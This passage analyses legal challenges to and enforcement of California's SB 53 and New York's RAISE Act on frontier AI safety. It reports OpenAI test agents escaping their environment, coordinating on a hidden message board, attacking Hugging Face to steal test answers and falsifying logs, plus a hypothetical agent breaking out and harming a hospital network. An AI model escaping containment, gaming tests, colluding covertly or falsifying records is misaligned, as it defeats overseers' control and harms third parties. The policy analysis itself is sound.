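The most useful precedent for a challenger to SB 53 is a case about a 2022 California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Elon Musk's company X sued, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the reports probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on controversial issues. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of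 the law. X also challenged a similar New York law, but a federal court dismissed that case in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit ruling matters more for SB 53 because federal judges in California have to follow it.

Another 2024 Ninth Circuit decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be an even closer match for SB 53. It concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, partly because it made companies give opinions about harm. SB 53 also makes companies assess risks and describe how they will reduce them.

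But both of those laws dealt with what people say online. A company that reported on hate speech had to reveal its judgements about its users' opinions, and the state could use the reports to press it to remove more posts. Under SB 53, a developer describes the dangers and safeguards of its own product, and it can state that its model poses little risk if it has reasonable grounds. SB 53's incident reports are much more like the safety reports that drug companies and airlines have long had to give regulators than like a report on disinformation.

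SB 53's requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is the part most vulnerable to a legal challenge. Experts disagree about how to measure these risks, so a court could treat a summary as opinion rather than fact. Even then, the court could strike down that requirement and leave the duty to report incidents in place. The requirements to disclose facts such as release dates and intended uses should be easy to defend.

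xAI has tested a different California disclosure law, AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. It sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). One of its claims is that forced publication takes its property without compensation. As the think tank LawAI notes, AB 2013 doesn't specify how detailed the "high-level summary" must be. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown what made its datasets distinctive enough to be trade secrets.

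A similar property claim against SB 53 would be weaker still, since the law allows developers to redact trade secrets.

### The interstate commerce argument

In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argued that many state AI laws could violate the dormant Commerce Clause. In its view, states may punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, but rules on how companies develop models affect the whole country and should be left to Congress. Developers generally train one model for the whole country, so a demanding rule in California can change what people in Ohio receive. The firm also worried that compliance costs would burden startups most.

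The Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling rejected only the simplest version of this argument. Six of the nine justices would still let courts weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and four would have let the pork producers continue their case.

SB 53 should do well under that test. It mostly requires companies to publish documents, and a framework posted on a website serves every state, whereas California's pork rule forced out-of-state farmers to change how they raised pigs. SB 53's thresholds exempt most startups. Many of the companies it covers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California, so the state is not shifting the cost onto out-of-state companies.

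Andreessen Horowitz's argument is stronger if many states require different frameworks, reports and deadlines. New York and Illinois made this less likely by following California's approach. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that such coordination could help the California and New York laws withstand federal challenges.

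The Justice Department would face another difficulty in suing over SB 53. In Colorado it relied only on equal protection, and SB 53 has no provisions on discrimination. A free speech claim would normally belong to the developers, few of whom have much reason to bring one. Anthropic supported the bill, and OpenAI, which lobbied against it in 2025, now wants a stronger version.

### The cyberattack that SB 53 missed

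In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them were using to communicate secretly, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Some also falsified parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident largely explains his conclusion. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The damage at Hugging Face was also far below the level of a catastrophe. The Assembly analysis shows that legislators had deliberately limited several kinds of incident to cases of actual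 harm.

Snow's conclusion is open to dispute. An incident is also reportable if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, and falsifying logs was not part of the task. The state could have argued that the falsified logs made the incident reportable, though it would have had to prove the increase in catastrophic risk, which is a vague standard.

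Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the company might also benefit from stricter rules because they would hinder its competitors.

### Compliance and enforcement

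Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already published voluntary safety frameworks before the law passed. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

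In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The state does not appear to have acted on the complaint. The dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53, because companies write their own frameworks and can word them loosely.

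The public can't check how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to handle incident reports.

Bonta's most important action against a frontier developer relies on laws older than SB 53. He opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and later served a subpoena. On 16 November he announced a lawsuit accusing the company of endangering the public and obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*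 cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These older statutes give Bonta a practical advantage because a court can order a company to stop a public nuisance, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, failing to follow them could violate SB 53.

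### California adds more AI rules

Newsom and Wiener condemned Trump's order when he signed it, and Wiener promised to go to court against any attempt to enforce it. The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 in its 2026 session, but it passed many other AI bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes one that would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers.

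Newsom also signed two laws on AI audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), neither law requires developers to undergo audits. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up implementation of the audit laws and to recommend by 16 November whether California should require independent checks, emergency shutdown mechanisms and broader incident reporting.

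A free speech challenge would be weaker against a shutdown requirement, because the requirement regulates what a company does rather than what it says. An interstate commerce challenge would be stronger, because a developer can't easily build a shutdown mechanism into its models for California alone.

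## New York: the RAISE Act is signed, amended and prepared for enforcement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. Legislators had passed a much stronger bill in June, and Hochul signed it only after they agreed to replace nearly all of its text with language based on California's SB 53. The replacement became law in March 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. Hochul had proposed the rewrite two days before Trump signed the order, so the signed order can't have prompted it.

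### The bill that passed in June 2025

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it reached Hochul only in December, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill.

According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The sponsors included distillation so that the law would apply to companies like China's DeepSeek.

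A covered developer had to write and follow a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents included events that harmed nobody but gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (Willkie, 2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The law was to take effect 90 days after the governor signed it.

The most disputed provision barred a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could ask a court to block the release. Bores compared this to tobacco companies learning early that cigarettes cause cancer and continuing to sell them. Lobbyists replied that the wording was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). Their objection had some merit. Courts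 also decide whether a risk was unreasonable in negligence cases, but usually after an injury, when they know what went wrong. Under the bill, a developer would have had to decide this before the public had used the model.

### Hochul proposed the rewrite before Trump signed the order

New York governors often demand changes to a bill in return for signing it. The governor signs the bill as passed, and legislators then pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, that makes the agreed changes.

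Tech groups were already pressing Hochul to reject the RAISE Act a month before the order, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported on 12 November. On Tuesday 9 December she sent legislators a draft that replaced the bill's entire text with that of SB 53, almost word for word. Dayen, in The American Prospect, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) both give that date. Trump signed the order two days later.

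However, a draft of the order had already leaked in November, and Trump said in the week of Hochul's proposal that he would sign an order creating "One Rulebook" for AI. Hochul acknowledged the same week that the order had become part of her decision-making, WRVO reported. The threat of federal action may therefore have made it more attractive to copy a law that companies already had to follow in California.

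Industry lobbying explains the draft at least as well. Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, wanted New York to match California because the two laws together would amount to a national standard. Tech:NYC had recently held a fundraiser for Hochul, Dayen noted. Bores had also recently held one, which raised $250,000, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Hochul's own explanation, in her signing memorandum, was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

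The sponsors regarded SB 53 as a minimum. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that people close to the talks expected a veto if Hochul insisted on copying SB 53 exactly. She compromised instead, and by 19 December the sponsors had won back the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new state office to oversee developers.

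| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft of 9 December | Law from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing an unsafe model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours, even for some events without harm | 15 days | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
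| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The text thus became stricter in the eight days after Trump signed the order. Hochul might have conceded even more without federal pressure, but the timeline suggests that she had already chosen California's model and then moved partway back towards the legislature. On the day she signed the act, she wrote on X that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" but that she did, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

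The later start date could be an exception. Press accounts of the 9 December draft list no such change, so Hochul and the legislators may have agreed on it after Trump signed the order. A simpler explanation is that the state needed time to set up the new office, which had no full-time employee until September 2026.

### The chapter amendment

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026. It passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). Until then the enacted text was still the June bill, with its release ban and $30 million fines. Its 90-day waiting period ended on 19 March, so the original act seems to have been technically in force for eight days, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

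Besides the release ban, the amendment removed the rules on distilled models and the attorney general's specific power to seek an injunction. Under the revenue test, a well-funded startup that has trained a frontier model but sells little does not count as a large developer. It must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but the attorney general can fine only large developers. Critics complained that the revenue test excludes Chinese companies. It does exclude some, but a laboratory owned by a conglomerate such as Alibaba would have to count the whole group's revenue.

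As in California, the law still places some indirect restraint on releases. The state can fine a large developer that releases a model without the safeguards its own framework requires.

The amendment kept the broad territorial reach that Representatives Evans and Langworthy had criticised in February, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

### What developers must do from January 2027

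New York's requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risks from internal use closely follow SB 53, so a company that complies in California already has most of the paperwork. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while Hochul's draft required only a description of how the developer approached them. New York's wording could give the attorney general a better case against a vague framework.

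Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the new office. The statement must name the company's main owners and three contacts for official inquiries, and the company must renew it every two years. Large developers also pay for the office through fees. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. The office will publish a list of those that have filed.

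The office can also write rules and consider adding reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some duties without a new statute. However, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions like those in SB 53.

The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, but the office must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2028. The office may also pass the reports and summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

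### One incident under two laws

Suppose a large developer is testing an AI agent on Monday 1 March 2027. At 9 am its engineers find logs suggesting that the agent has escaped the test and shut down part of a hospital's network. The hospital has told them that the outage injured a patient. The engineers need until Friday 5 March to confirm that their agent was responsible.

Both states treat a loss of control that injures someone as a critical safety incident. New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred, so the report is due by 9 am on Thursday, a day before the engineers are certain. California allows 15 days from discovery, and its law covers only incidents the company definitely knows about, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). On that reading, the company has until 20 March.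 Both laws require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the agent is still inside the network and patients are in imminent danger.

A company that missed both deadlines would risk a fine of up to $1 million in each state. If it missed them again after a second incident, the maximum would still be $1 million in California but $3 million in New York. Neither fine would be a large expense for a company with billions in revenue. The earlier report probably matters more, because officials would hear about the hospital while they could still respond.

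New York's shorter deadline would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The attack injured nobody, and the amended RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53, so New York officials could have reached the same conclusion as California's. The falsified logs would have left the same room for argument. The June 2025 bill would probably have required a report, because agents that break out of a test and attack another company are fairly good evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. On this point, aligning the two laws weakened New York's more than the difference in fines suggests.

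### The state prepares to enforce the law

The new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. He became deputy director, responsible for overseeing the law's implementation.

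At the same event, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that she called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official responded that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy".

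DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and told large developers to register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

A week later, on 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her economic justice division. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce state laws on chatbots and intimate images. In September, James's office had publicised a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, which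 may partly make up for the act's lack of whistleblower rules.

Gounardes is already trying to recover some of what he gave up. In late October he and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a "RAISE Act 2.0" that, like the June 2025 bill, would cover developers based on spending instead of revenue. The threshold would be more than $1 billion spent on frontier models over three years. State-licensed examiners would check companies' safety claims, DIGIT could limit the computing power used for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Hochul's talk of a kill switch suggests some openness to stricter rules, but she has not committed to this bill.

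### Who could sue, and when

As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any company appears to have sued over the RAISE Act. The Task Force can sue before New York punishes anyone under the act, but it would face the same difficulty as in California, because the act has no provisions on discrimination.

A large developer could also sue before the law takes effect if it can show a credible threat of enforcement. xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act almost three months before that law was due to take effect. In New York, large developers could cite their duty to register by a set deadline. Smaller frontier developers would have a harder time, because the act sets no fines for them. A trade association such as NetChoice, which lobbied against the bill, could sue on behalf of members that the law covers.

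Companies may prefer to register and wait, because a developer could still raise its constitutional objections as a defence if James later sought a fine. By then it would also know how strictly the state interprets the law. The Ninth Circuit's rulings against California's disclosure laws would not bind a court in New York. Even if a court struck down one requirement, under the amendment's severability clause it should leave the rest in force.
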